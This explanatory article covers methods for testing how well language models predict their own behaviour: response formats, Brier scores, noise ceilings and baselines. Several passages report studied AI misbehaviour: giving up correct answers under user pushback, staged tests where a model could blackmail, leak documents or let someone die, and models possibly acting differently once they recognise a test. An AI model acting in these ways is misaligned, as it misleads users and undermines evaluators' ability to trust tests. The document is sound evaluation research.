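# How accurately language models predict their own behaviour, and how the response format changes the answer

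## What does it mean for a language model to predict its own behaviour?

A self-prediction is a language model's statement about what it would do in a situation described to it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They generate text and, increasingly, act by calling software tools or sending messages. Much of what they say about themselves is hard to check, but a self-prediction is easier to check because researchers can put the model in the situation and record what it does.

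A language model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may abandon its answer when the user insists that a different option is right, which is a form of what researchers call sycophancy. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 20 questions per subject from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, they measured the share of initially correct answers that a model abandoned under pushback. They also asked each model to predict its behaviour. The prompt described the exchange, named the subject, and asked in how many out of 100 such situations the model would change its answer.

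That gives a predicted number and a counted number for each condition, meaning one type of situation in a test. What the model does when placed in the situation is its measured behaviour, and the counted share is the condition's behaviour rate.

### Why the target is usually a rate

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so it makes sense to ask how often it gives a particular one. The answers can vary because the model's text is built from randomly chosen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The model then repeats the computation with that token added to the text.

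In the pushback case, the question, the model's first answer and the user's objection together form the prompt. Suppose the model then assigns probability 0.6 to "I", the start of "I still think it is B", and 0.3 to "You", the start of "You're right". The rest of the reply tends to follow from whichever token is sampled, so the same model given the same prompt can keep its answer in one run and abandon it in another.

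Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 1 the software draws from the probabilities as the model computed them, lower values favour the likelier tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the likeliest. Output often still varies at temperature 0, although in theory it should not. Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company traced the difference to the server, which processes many users' requests in batches. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so changes the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM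 Inference* describes the same sensitivity to batch size and to the number and version of the processors. The effect is worst in models that write out their reasoning before answering, since a tiny early difference can lead to different reasoning later.

One run shows only what a model did once, so researchers estimate what it tends to do by repeating the run and taking the share of runs in which the action occurs. Repetition costs money, and the estimate becomes precise only slowly. If the true rate is 30%, twenty runs leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 20). But models can be retested more cleanly than people. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that humans cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a model can answer the same question afresh any number of times.

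### Two things called "the distribution over future behaviour"

"The distribution over a model's future behaviour" can mean either of two quantities, which are easy to confuse.

One thing a language model can be asked to predict is how its responses vary over repeated runs of a single prompt. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked beforehand for the second letter of its reply, the model would put 70% on "a" if it were perfectly calibrated, since both "cat" and "bat" have it. The researchers estimated such distributions by sampling each prompt 20 times at temperature 1.

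The other quantity is how often the model takes an action across many situations of one kind, such as pushback on history questions. This rate reflects both the differences between prompts and the randomness in the model's responses to each prompt.

Suppose a model gives way in 40% of exchanges about history. It might give way every single time on eight of the twenty questions and never on the other twelve. Or it might give way in four runs out of ten on each of the twenty. A count with one run per question comes out near eight in both cases and cannot tell them apart. Wang separates the two sources of variation with the law of total variance, which carries over directly. Write $p_i$ for the rate on question $i$ and $\bar p$ for the average over questions. Then

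$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

The left side is the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. All of it comes from differences between questions for the model that always yields on eight questions, and from sampling for the model that yields 40% of the time on every question. For a model that yields 70% of the time on half the questions and 10% on the other half, 0.09 comes from differences between questions and 0.15 from sampling.

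Whether a prediction is accurate therefore depends on whether it is about a whole topic or a single question. For the model that always yields on eight history questions and never on the others, a prediction of 40% is exactly right for history as a whole but wrong for each question, where the true rate is either 0% or 100%.

Predicting the two quantities may also require different knowledge. Binder and colleagues, who use the word self-prediction only for single prompts, suggest that a model could make such predictions by self-simulation, which means internally computing its reply to the prompt and then reading a property off that reply. A model has no such direct method for predicting a rate over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that such a rate exists only in how the model responds, and that no single pass of computation contains it. They have not tested this interpretation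 by examining the model's internals. If they are right, skill at one kind of prediction would be poor evidence of skill at the other.

The rate also depends on which situations are counted. The experimenter measures it on twenty specific questions, but a model asked about "situations like this" has to supply its own set, perhaps with gentler users or easier questions. Blandfort and Pawar avoid this mismatch in a second version of the task. They show the model each exact test item, ask for a prediction on that item alone, and average the predictions over the condition's first 20 items to get a predicted rate.

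### The same question in different formats

The response format is the form in which the model must answer. The table shows the pushback question in five formats, plus a reading that involves no further question. The wordings and replies are illustrative. Each prompt would first describe the exchange, in which the model has answered a history question correctly and the user insists on another option.

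| Format | Wording | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary self-report | Would you switch to the user's option? Answer yes or no. | No |
| Stated probability | In how many of 100 such exchanges would you switch to the user's option? | 30 |
| Stated distribution | Give a probability for each: keep your answer; switch to the user's option; switch to some other option; anything else. The numbers must sum to 1. | 0.60, 0.30, 0.02, 0.08 |
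| Rating | How likely are you to switch, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely)? | 3 |
| Paired comparison | In situation A the question is about history, in situation B about chemistry. In which are you more likely to switch? | B |
| Token probability | The yes-or-no question above, with the probability of "yes" read from the model's computation | 0.27 |

A binary self-report is the simplest of these, but it is ambiguous when the model's behaviour varies between runs. If the model switches in 30% of runs, answering "no" to "Would you switch?" is correct about the typical run but misleading about the rest. Binder and colleagues avoid this problem by checking each answer against a single run at temperature 0, in a separate conversation. They ask about a property of the reply, such as "Would your answer have been either B or D here?" If they asked the model what it would reply, it could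 ignore the word "would" and answer the original question instead of predicting its behaviour.

A stated probability is a number that the model writes out. It can refer to a frequency, as in the table, or to the chance of an action in one particular exchange, which are the two quantities from the previous section. Blandfort and Pawar end their frequency question by telling the model to reply with a single whole-number percentage from 0 to 100.

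In a stated distribution, the model gives a probability for each of several possible actions. The format comes from work on other subjects. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), the model proposes a few answers to a factual question, always including "None of the above", and gives them confidences that sum to 1. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) has the model predict how a group of people would answer a survey question. If the question is how much they trust vaccines, the model might assign 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 to the four options. To use the format for a model's own behaviour, someone must first list the possible actions and include a catch-all option for any the list misses. If there are only two possible actions, the distribution gives the same information as a single stated probability.

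Questionnaires often use ratings, and have long used them to ask people about their own intentions. A 3 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to a fixed frequency. Researchers can use ratings to rank conditions, but to compare ratings with a measured rate, they need a rule for converting points into percentages.

In the paired comparison, the model only judges which of two situations makes the action more likely, and many such judgments produce a ranking of conditions. The ranking doesn't show how likely the action is in any of them, so a model could rank all 57 subjects correctly without knowing whether it gives way in 5% of cases or 50%. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, Blandfort and Pawar swap the order of A and B in half of the runs. In one variant they also allow the answer "EQUAL".

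A token probability differs from the other five because the model does not state it. A researcher with access to the model's computation reads off the probability it assigns to a word, such as "yes", as the next word. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) distinguishes measuring a probability directly from asking for a judgment in a prompt. The meaning of the probability also depends on where the researcher reads it. After a question about the model's own conduct, the probability of "yes" is a graded version of the binary self-report. In the middle of the exchange itself, the probability of "You're right" is part of the behaviour, so using it as a self-prediction would be a mistake.

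Token probabilities also have practical limits. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that when a model reasons before it answers, each run produces its own chain of reasoning, and the answer probabilities depend on that chain. If half the chains end with "yes" at 0.95 and half with "yes" at 0.05, the model says yes in 50% of runs, though no single run shows a probability near 0.5. Long actions are also hard to measure this way. No single token stands for "sends the confidential file", so a researcher would have to multiply the probabilities of a whole sequence of tokens for that action and for each alternative. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) says that one distribution over 300 airport codes takes 300 to 900 passes through the model, and that most companies selling access reveal only the few most likely tokens.

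People can also confuse these numbers with the share of yeses a researcher records after asking the same yes-or-no self-prediction question many times. The answers can vary between runs because each reply is sampled text. A model that answers "yes" in 30 of 100 runs has not stated a probability of 30%, and it may answer "5" when asked for a percentage. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* treats token probabilities, repeated single choices and stated distributions as three separate quantities.

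### Why anyone asks, and what an answer would have to contain

There is little need to ask a model how it would respond to pushback, because anyone with access to it can run the exchange and count the results. Binder and colleagues concede that the same is true of their own tasks. Self-predictions are of more interest for situations that are harder to stage. Blandfort and Pawar observe that behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long interactions with tools and several parties are expensive to build and difficult to measure faithfully. In one of their tests, the model plays an airline's customer-service agent, and a simulated customer demands something the airline's policy forbids. Testing the model's behaviour on each task takes eight episodes of up to 40 steps, while a self-prediction takes one short prompt.

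Other situations are too dangerous to stage except as fiction, such as giving a model real secrets and blackmail material. Researchers instead build imitations with invented companies and emails, but a model that recognises the imitation may behave differently in it, and Blandfort and Pawar say their controls cannot detect whether this happens. A trustworthy self-prediction would be most useful in these cases, where there is no count of the model's real behaviour to check it against. Trusting one means relying on how accurately the model has predicted itself in situations that people can stage, and assuming that this accuracy carries over.

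Whether a more detailed format improves that record depends on three separate questions.

First, a yes-or-no answer can hide differences that a percentage would show. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it gives way in 5% of exchanges about mathematics and 45% of those about law. If it can only answer yes or no about whether it gives way in a typical exchange, it should answer "no" for both subjects, since both rates are below 50%.

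The second is whether the model knows enough about its own behaviour to use the format. A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 possible answers, but a model that doesn't know on which subjects it gives way can guess, or write the same number for every subject. In that case, the finer scale adds no information about its behaviour.

The third question is whether the knowledge is about this model in particular. A model might predict its own rates quite well because it has read a great deal about how AI assistants like itself behave. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar use a generic-subject control, in which they ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the generic answers track the model's behaviour just as closely, asking the model about itself has not improved accuracy. The answers could still be useful forecasts, but a developer who wants to know how a new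 model differs from its predecessors could learn as much by asking another model.

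## Why might a probability say more than a yes or a no?

Economists faced this question in consumer surveys long before language models existed. In the 1950s and 1960s, interviewers in the United States regularly asked households whether they planned to buy a car, and forecasters used the share who said yes to predict sales. The forecasts were not very accurate. Juster (1966) points out in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys* that households that had said no usually made most of the purchases.

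Unforeseen events could explain some of this, since a household with no plans to buy a car may find that its old one has broken down. The economist F. Thomas Juster thought the yes-or-no question also contributed. He argued that people say yes only if their chance of buying is above some cutoff, so "no" covers everyone below it, including many who may well buy.

The cutoff also depends on the question's wording. Juster, in *What Does an Intentions Survey Measure?* (1966), uses his own summer holiday as an example. He had made no plans, but he would very probably take his family somewhere. If asked whether he "expected" to go, he would probably say yes. He would say he didn't know if asked whether he "intended" to, and no if asked whether he "planned" to. If asked for the chances, he would say something like nine in ten.

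### What people who said no went on to buy

Juster tested the idea with the US Census Bureau in July 1964. A few days after the Bureau's regular survey of buying intentions, interviewers went back to a random sample of the same households and asked how likely someone in the family was to buy a car in the next 6, 12 or 24 months. Respondents picked one of eleven steps on a card, each with a phrase and a number, from "no chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)" to "certain, practically certain (99 in 100)". The interviewers returned in January 1965 to find out who had bought a car.

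Juster's *Empirical Evidence* (1966) counts 67 car purchases, 32 of them by the 300 households that had said no in the intentions survey. Of those 300, 180 had chosen the lowest step on the probability scale for all three periods, and they made 8 purchases. The other 120 had chosen a higher step for at least one period, and they made 24. The purchase rate was therefore about 4% in the first group and 20% in the second, a difference that the yes-or-no answers did not show.

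Across all households, the stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the stated intentions did. Once Juster accounted for the probabilities, the intentions explained almost nothing more. The result was weaker for household appliances, where the intentions still helped a little.

The probabilities separated likely buyers from unlikely ones better than they predicted the overall purchase rate. On average, households gave a 12% chance of buying a car within six months, but 17% bought one, even though a strike had cut the supply of new cars that autumn.

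Two earlier trials suggest that a finer scale does not help by itself. In one, interviewers gave 97 households a card called a "Plan-o-meter", with a scale from 0 to 10, and asked about their plans to buy various products. Answers bunched at 0, 5 and 10, the only labelled points, and splitting the answers into two groups explained purchases about as well as the whole scale did. Juster thought this was still a question about plans, so anyone without a plan would answer zero whatever their chance of buying. The other trial, in a Detroit suburb, asked about chances, but only the midpoint of the scale had a number ("50-50"), and suspiciously many people chose it. That peak disappeared in the 1964 experiment, where every step had a number.

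### What a yes reveals in the best case

The people in these surveys may have answered badly. To set that possibility aside, the economist Manski (1989) asked in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* what a researcher could learn from yes-or-no answers if everyone answered as well as possible.

In this best case, each respondent knows the exact probability $p$ that they will act, but they can't know whether they will, because that depends on events that have not happened yet. A household's action might depend on a breakdown or a pay rise. A language model's action depends on the random draw of tokens and any details of the situation that the question leaves out. If a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, the best answer is yes when $p$ is at least 0.5 and no when it is lower.

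A researcher who sees only the answers therefore learns which half of the scale each $p$ is in. The behaviour rate among those who say yes, $r_{\text{yes}}$, must be between 0.5 and 1, and the rate among those who say no, $r_{\text{no}}$, must be between 0 and 0.5. If a share $Y$ of respondents say yes, the overall rate $R$ is

$$R = Y\,r_{\text{yes}} + (1-Y)\,r_{\text{no}}.$$

Putting in the lowest possible values for both groups, and then the highest, gives Manski's bounds:

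$$0.5\,Y \;\le\; R \;\le\; Y + 0.5\,(1-Y).$$

The gap between the bounds is always 0.5. Asking more people makes the estimate of $Y$ more precise, but it doesn't narrow the gap.

Manski's most extreme example is a population in which everyone has a 51% chance of acting. All of them say yes and about half of them act, yet nobody has misjudged themselves. He makes the same point about an American fertility survey in which 40.5% of the women said in 1970 that they intended to have more children, and 34.0% had a child in the next five years. When 40.5% say yes, anywhere from about 20% to 70% could have a child even if every woman knew her own chances perfectly, but the demographers who ran the study treated the difference as an error that needed explaining.

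Some answers do fall outside the bounds. Manski looked at young Americans who said in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing a year later. Of the men who expected to be working, 80% were, compared with 42% of the men who did not expect to be, which fits the best case. But of those who expected to be taking vocational courses, only about 16% were. At least half should have been if they knew their chances and followed the rule, unless a shock affected many of them at once. The same check works on a language model. If the model answers yes for a group of conditions but shows the behaviour only 16% of the time on average across them, either its estimates of its own rates are wrong or it isn't using a cutoff of 0.5.

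Suppose a model takes some action at rates of 0.02, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 in four conditions, and can predict all four rates exactly. It answers yes only for the last condition, so $Y$ is 0.25 and the bounds are 0.125 and 0.625. The true average is 0.3925. If the model gave probabilities instead, a researcher could average them to get exactly 0.3925, and would also know the rate in each condition.

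Even these wide bounds depend on knowing the cutoff, and Juster's holiday example shows how easily it can shift. With the same 25% of yes answers, the overall rate would be between 0.025 and 0.325 if the cutoff were 0.1, and between 0.225 and 0.925 if it were 0.9. If the researcher doesn't know the cutoff, the answers don't rule out any rate. Some surveys add "uncertain" as a third option, but Manski notes that the researcher would then need to know two cutoffs, and that these may differ from person to person.

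### Why the share of yes answers can miss the behaviour rate

In Manski's best case, asking a model the yes-or-no question a hundred times and taking the share of yes answers gives a poor estimate of the probability. The share would be 0% for a model that shows the behaviour 45% of the time and 100% for one that shows it 51% of the time, even though the two behave almost identically.

In practice a model's answers may vary, but the share of yes answers still need not match its behaviour rate. Suppose that each time the model answers, it makes a new estimate of its rate and says yes if the estimate is above 50%. Suppose also that the estimates are normally distributed around the true rate, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In the four conditions, where the true rates are 2%, 30%, 45% and 80%, the model then says yes about 0%, 2%, 31% and 100% of the time. These shares put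 the conditions in the right order but are poor estimates of the rates, because they measure how often the model's estimate is above 50%.

The two numbers would match if the model answered by simulating one random run of the situation and reporting the result, a form of the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. But this makes each answer less accurate. At a rate of 30%, a simulated run and a real run disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), whereas a model that always says no is wrong only 30% of the time. A model trying to get each answer right therefore has no reason to make its share of yes answers match its behaviour.

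### How much the number is worth

The Brier score can be used to compare the two formats. It is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model acts and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Yes-or-no answers can be scored the same way by counting yes as a prediction of 1 and no as a prediction of 0.

If the model says no and its behaviour rate is $p$, the squared error is 1 in the runs where it acts and 0 in the others, so the expected score is $p$. If it says yes, the expected score is $1-p$. The correct yes-or-no answer therefore has an expected score equal to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Call that $m$. If the model instead states a probability $q$, its expected score is

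$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the randomness of the behaviour, and no prediction made beforehand can remove it. The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for stating the wrong number. An exact probability has no such penalty and scores $p(1-p)$, which is the same as $m(1-m)$. Its advantage over the correct yes-or-no answer is

$$m - m(1-m) = m^2.$$

The table applies this to the four conditions. The last column shows how far off a stated probability can be and still beat the correct yes-or-no answer.

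| Behaviour rate | Correct answer | Score of that answer | Score of exact probability | Gain | Stated values that still win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | Between 0 and 0.04 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.090 | Between 0 and 0.60 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.450 | 0.248 | 0.203 | Between 0 and 0.90 |
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.040 | Between 0.60 and 1 |
| Average | | 0.243 | 0.159 | 0.083 | |

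About 60% of the total gain comes from the condition with a rate of 0.45, and almost none comes from the one with a rate of 0.02. Because the gain is a square, it shrinks quickly as behaviour becomes more predictable.

Some of the gain is due to the harsh rule that counts "no" as a prediction of 0%. Researchers could replace each "no" with the average rate among the conditions where the model said no, which is about 0.257 here, and each "yes" with 0.80. The average score would then fall from 0.243 to 0.183 without any further information from the model. The remaining gap to 0.159 exists because the model gives the same answer for 2%, 30% and 45%. Researchers have to measure the behaviour before they can make this correction, so they can't use it for situations nobody has tested.

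A small gain in Brier score can also correspond to a difference that matters. A model that leaks a confidential file in 2% of the cases where it could will leak it about 20,000 times in a million such cases. "No" is still the correct answer to whether it would leak the file in a typical case, and answering 2% instead improves the score by only 0.0004. For rare and harmful actions, a yes-or-no question with a lower cutoff may be more useful, such as whether the chance is above 1%. Manski's cutoff of 0.5 follows from treating both kinds of error as equally bad. If missing a leak is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is 1%.

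### When the number makes the prediction worse

We have assumed so far that the model's estimates of its rates are accurate. Suppose instead that it acts in 5% of runs but states a probability of 20%. The answer "no" would have scored 0.05. The stated probability scores 0.0475 for the randomness plus 0.0225 for the error, or 0.07 in total, so giving a probability has made the prediction worse. In general, a stated probability scores worse than the correct yes-or-no answer when its error, $|q-p|$, is larger than $m$. At a rate of 5%, the model has to state a number below 10% to score better than "no". At a rate of 45%, any number between 0% and 90% scores better.

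This comparison assumes that the yes-or-no answer is correct, but a model that misjudges its rate may get that answer wrong too. If it shows the behaviour in 45% of runs but estimates 60%, answering yes scores 0.55, while stating 60% scores 0.27 (lower is better). If its estimate is below 50%, stating it beats answering no as long as the estimate is less than twice the true rate.

A model can also get a good Brier score without knowing how the conditions differ. If it wrote 39% for all four, its average score would be about 0.238, slightly better than the 0.243 for four correct yes-or-no answers. Yet only the yes-or-no answers show which condition has the high rate. So a lower Brier score for percentages than for yes-or-no answers may only mean that the model avoided claiming certainty.

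### Percent-chance questions about voting

In *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, Delavande and Manski (2010) directly compared the two kinds of question in people. They asked members of an internet panel for the percent chance that they would vote for Barack Obama if they voted at all. They also asked the usual verbal questions about which candidate people would choose if the election were held that day and, for the undecided, which way they leaned. They repeated both kinds of question every two weeks from August and asked people in November how they had voted.

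To compare the two, they fitted a statistical model that predicted each person's vote from their answers. The model assigned each verbal answer the voting rate observed among the people who chose it, so the comparison did not treat words as claims of certainty. The figures below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Answers used | Early August | Mid-September | Late October |
|---|---|---|---|
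| Words only | 0.240 | 0.213 | 0.140 |
| Percentages only | 0.223 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| Both | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.136 |

Percentages predicted votes better than words in August, when voters were least certain, but worse just before the election. Delavande and Manski had not expected this, but thought it reasonable in hindsight, since percentages are useful for expressing uncertainty and voters had less of it by October. The algebra partly supports this explanation, because an exact number adds less as people's chances approach 0% or 100%. But an exact number should never predict worse than a word, so the October percentages must have contained errors or left something out.

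In September, people's stated leanings clearly separated voters whom their probabilities did not. The median person leaning towards Obama and the median person leaning towards his opponent, John McCain, both gave a 50% chance of voting for Obama. Yet among those who went on to vote, 72% of the first group chose Obama, compared with only 21% of the second. The groups were small, with 37 and 33 people, but this difference helps to explain why using both kinds of answer worked best in all three months.

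People were good at estimating how likely they were to vote at all. Those who said in September that they would "probably" vote gave an average chance of 73%, and 75% of them later reported voting. For "probably not", both figures were 23%. Individual estimates within the "probably" group varied widely, with the middle half running from 50% to 90%, and the word alone doesn't show that range. Percentages can show such differences for a language model too, if it estimates its own rates about as accurately as these voters did. If the model nearly always behaves the same way, there is little variation to show, and an error of a few points can make the percentage less accurate than a plain yes or no.

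## How is a model's self-prediction tested?

Researchers choose a set of conditions, measure how often the model acts in each, and ask the model in a separate conversation to predict its behaviour. They then score the predictions and check whether someone could have done as well without asking the model.

### Choosing conditions and measuring the behaviour

The model has to act more often in some conditions than in others, or there are no differences to predict. Blandfort and Pawar had this problem in a test with 24 conditions in which a model could resort to blackmail, leak documents or let someone die. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did none of these things in 20 runs of each condition, so the researchers left both models out of the scoring for that test. A count of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero, because a model that acts 10% of the time has a 12% chance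 of never acting in 20 runs.

The choice of action also affects what the test measures. In another of their tests, the model predicts how often it will answer exam questions correctly. A model could know exactly what it would write and still predict badly, because it doesn't know which of its answers are right. Whether it calls a forbidden tool depends only on its own behaviour, and software can detect the call. Free text needs a grader, which in this study was another language model. The researchers used a second model to grade the first grader's responses, so that no model graded itself.

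Researchers should hold back some test conditions until the end, because the best of several prompt versions will look good partly by luck. Blandfort and Pawar tried several versions of each prompt. For the tests based on MMLU, they used 34 of the 57 subjects to choose a version and reported results for the other 23.

As the first section noted, the measured rate is only an estimate. With a true rate of $p$ and $n$ independent runs, its standard error is

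$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.3$, the standard error is about 0.09 with 25 runs and 0.046 with 100, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

### The noise ceiling

Because of this error, even a perfect predictor would not correlate perfectly with the measured rates. Suppose the predictor states the true rate $p_i$ for every condition. The measured rates vary more than the true ones, because the sampling error adds variance of its own. That error is unrelated to the true rates, so the covariance between predictions and measurements is just $\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest correlation a perfect predictor can expect, which is the noise ceiling:

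$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \operatorname{mean}[p_i(1-p_i)/n]}}.$$

If the true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the ceiling on the correlation is about 0.75 with 25 runs per condition and 0.91 with 100. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the ceiling falls to 0.48 with 25 runs and 0.74 with 100. A correlation of 0.45 would therefore be close to the ceiling with a 5-point standard deviation and 25 runs, but about half the ceiling with a 10-point standard deviation and 100 runs.

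Researchers don't know the true rates, so they estimate the ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar use the rates they measured to simulate pairs of repeat measurements, then calculate the correlation between the two measurements. This correlation is called the reliability, and its square root is the ceiling. The method can overestimate the ceiling slightly because the measured rates already contain some noise. Blandfort and Pawar drop any combination of model and test with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71.

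Correlations are also less reliable when a test has few conditions. If predictions and behaviour are unrelated, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.4 across seven conditions and about 0.2 across 23. Blandfort and Pawar use between 7 and 33 conditions in each test, so they base their conclusions on averages over many models and tests.

### Asking for the prediction

The prediction and the behaviour have to come from separate conversations. Otherwise, the model can report its earlier behaviour instead of predicting it, or may act to match its earlier prediction.

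Researchers also have to decide how much to tell the model. Blandfort and Pawar give it a general description of the situation, its own measured rates in other conditions, or the exact test items. They ask for predictions at temperature 0 but measure behaviour over repeated samples, with a temperature of 0.7 for the airline agent. They acknowledge that this mismatch could shift all the predictions up or down, but it shouldn't affect how well the predictions rank the conditions.

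Some models refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about misusing tools under pressure when its reasoning was switched on, but refused when it was off. If researchers drop refusals, they may be comparing two settings on different sets of questions. If they count them as wrong, a low score may reflect refusals rather than wrong predictions.

### What each score rewards

Researchers use several scores, and a prediction can do well on one and badly on another.

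- Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that match what the model did.
- Correlation measures how closely the predictions and the measured rates rise and fall together across conditions. Adding 20 points to every prediction doesn't change it.
- The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, also depends only on order. Take one run in which the model acted and one in which it didn't, both at random. The AUC is the chance that the prediction was higher for the run in which it acted, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.
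- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and measured rates.
- Signed bias is the average of the predicted rate minus the measured rate, so a negative value means that the model understates how often it acts.
- The Brier score, described in the previous section, depends on both the level of the predictions and how well they separate the conditions.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action at rates of 0%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% in five conditions. The table shows the expected scores for four sets of predictions. For accuracy, any prediction below 50% counts as a "no".

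| Predictions (%) | Accuracy | Correlation | AUC | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 96% | Undefined | 0.50 | 4 points | −4 points | 0.040 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 96% | Undefined | 0.50 | 2.8 points | 0 | 0.038 |
| 20, 24, 26, 30, 40 | 96% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 24 points | +24 points | 0.096 |
| 0, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 96% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |

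Always predicting 0% is off by only 4 points on average, because the behaviour is rare, but it doesn't show which condition is riskiest. The predictions in the third row rank the conditions perfectly but overstate every rate by at least 20 points. Accuracy is the same in every row. Even exact predictions have an AUC of only 0.74, since most runs in the riskiest condition still end without the harmful action.

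When Blandfort and Pawar asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B how often it would give way to pushback on each MMLU subject, it answered 0% every time. They count a constant answer like this as a correlation of zero. They also report mean absolute error and signed bias, because correlation alone would not show that a model ranks its conditions well but understates the rate in all of them.

### Predictors that never ask the model

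A model can score highly without self-knowledge, because some behaviour is easy to predict. If a model chooses even numbers 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is 80% accurate.

Blandfort and Pawar use a stronger comparison, predicting each model's rates from the average measured rates of the other models in the study. For pushback, this average correlated at 0.37 with Llama-3.3-70B's actual behaviour. The correlation for Llama's own predictions reached only 0.20, even when it was given the exact test items.

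The same average helps to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. If the other models' rates have a correlation of $r_{\text{pool}}$ with the target model's measured rates, and the noise ceiling is $c$, then

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

is the share of the reliable variation that the other models' behaviour doesn't explain. With a correlation of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.75, the share is 0.36. Blandfort and Pawar put it at about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and at up to about 0.97 for the airline agent. A model that fails to show self-knowledge on the exam questions therefore hasn't failed at much. The estimate depends on which other models are in the study, and it is an upper limit, since some of a model's peculiarities may be stable and still be impossible for it to report.

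A model that beats this average might still be relying on general knowledge of AI assistants, so the researchers also use the generic-subject control.

### Comparing formats fairly

A comparison of response formats should change only the format. If the percentage question shows the model the exact test items and the yes-or-no question only describes them, any difference could come from the extra information. Each format therefore needs the same items, the same description of the situation, the same separation between the prediction and test sessions, and the same treatment of refusals. The formats also need the same number of attempts, because an average of ten answers is less noisy than a single answer.

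Scoring is harder, since a yes or a no is not a rate. There are three reasonable ways to turn it into one:

1. Count yes as 1 and no as 0.
2. Ask the question many times and use the share of yes answers.
3. Look up how often the model acted after saying yes, and after saying no, on a separate set of items, and use those two rates as the predictions.

Scoring yes-or-no answers as 0 and 1, rather than as rates measured on separate items, can change which response format scores better. Suppose a model says no for 80% of the test items and acts in 12% of those cases. It says yes for the other 20% and acts in 55% of them. Counting its answers as 0 and 1 gives a Brier score of 0.186, where lower is better. If the separate items gave the same two rates, replacing each "no" with 0.12 and each "yes" with 0.55 would lower the score to 0.134. A percentage format that scores 0.15 would therefore do better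 than the yes-or-no format under the first method and worse under the second.

Using the share of yes answers penalises the yes-or-no format less than the 0-or-1 rule does, but that share need not be close to the behaviour rate, as the previous section explained. The correction in the third method is the most favourable to the yes-or-no format. Researchers who use it should also correct the percentages with the same separate items, because otherwise the comparison will favour the yes-or-no answers. A paired comparison produces only an order, so comparing it fairly with percentages requires correlation or a similar measure of ranking.

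### What Binder and colleagues found

Blandfort and Pawar built part of their study on an October 2024 experiment in which Binder and colleagues tested whether models can learn to predict themselves. Binder's team used the hypothetical questions described earlier, about a property of the model's reply to a single prompt, such as its second character or whether it favours the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, because otherwise a model could write down its full reply and read off the second character.

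Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time and Llama 70B 26.4%.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with correct answers about its own behaviour. On six kinds of task that were not in this training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4% and Llama 70B's to 48.5%.

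A model could improve like this by learning general patterns in its behaviour from the examples. To rule that out, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first from the same number and mix of examples. If the examples contained everything useful, a capable second model should do as well. But GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B correctly only 31.8% of the time, about 17 points below Llama's accuracy on itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, which was also below GPT-4o's accuracy on itself. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than a second model did.

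More training data narrowed the gap a little. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, leaving a gap of about 13 points.

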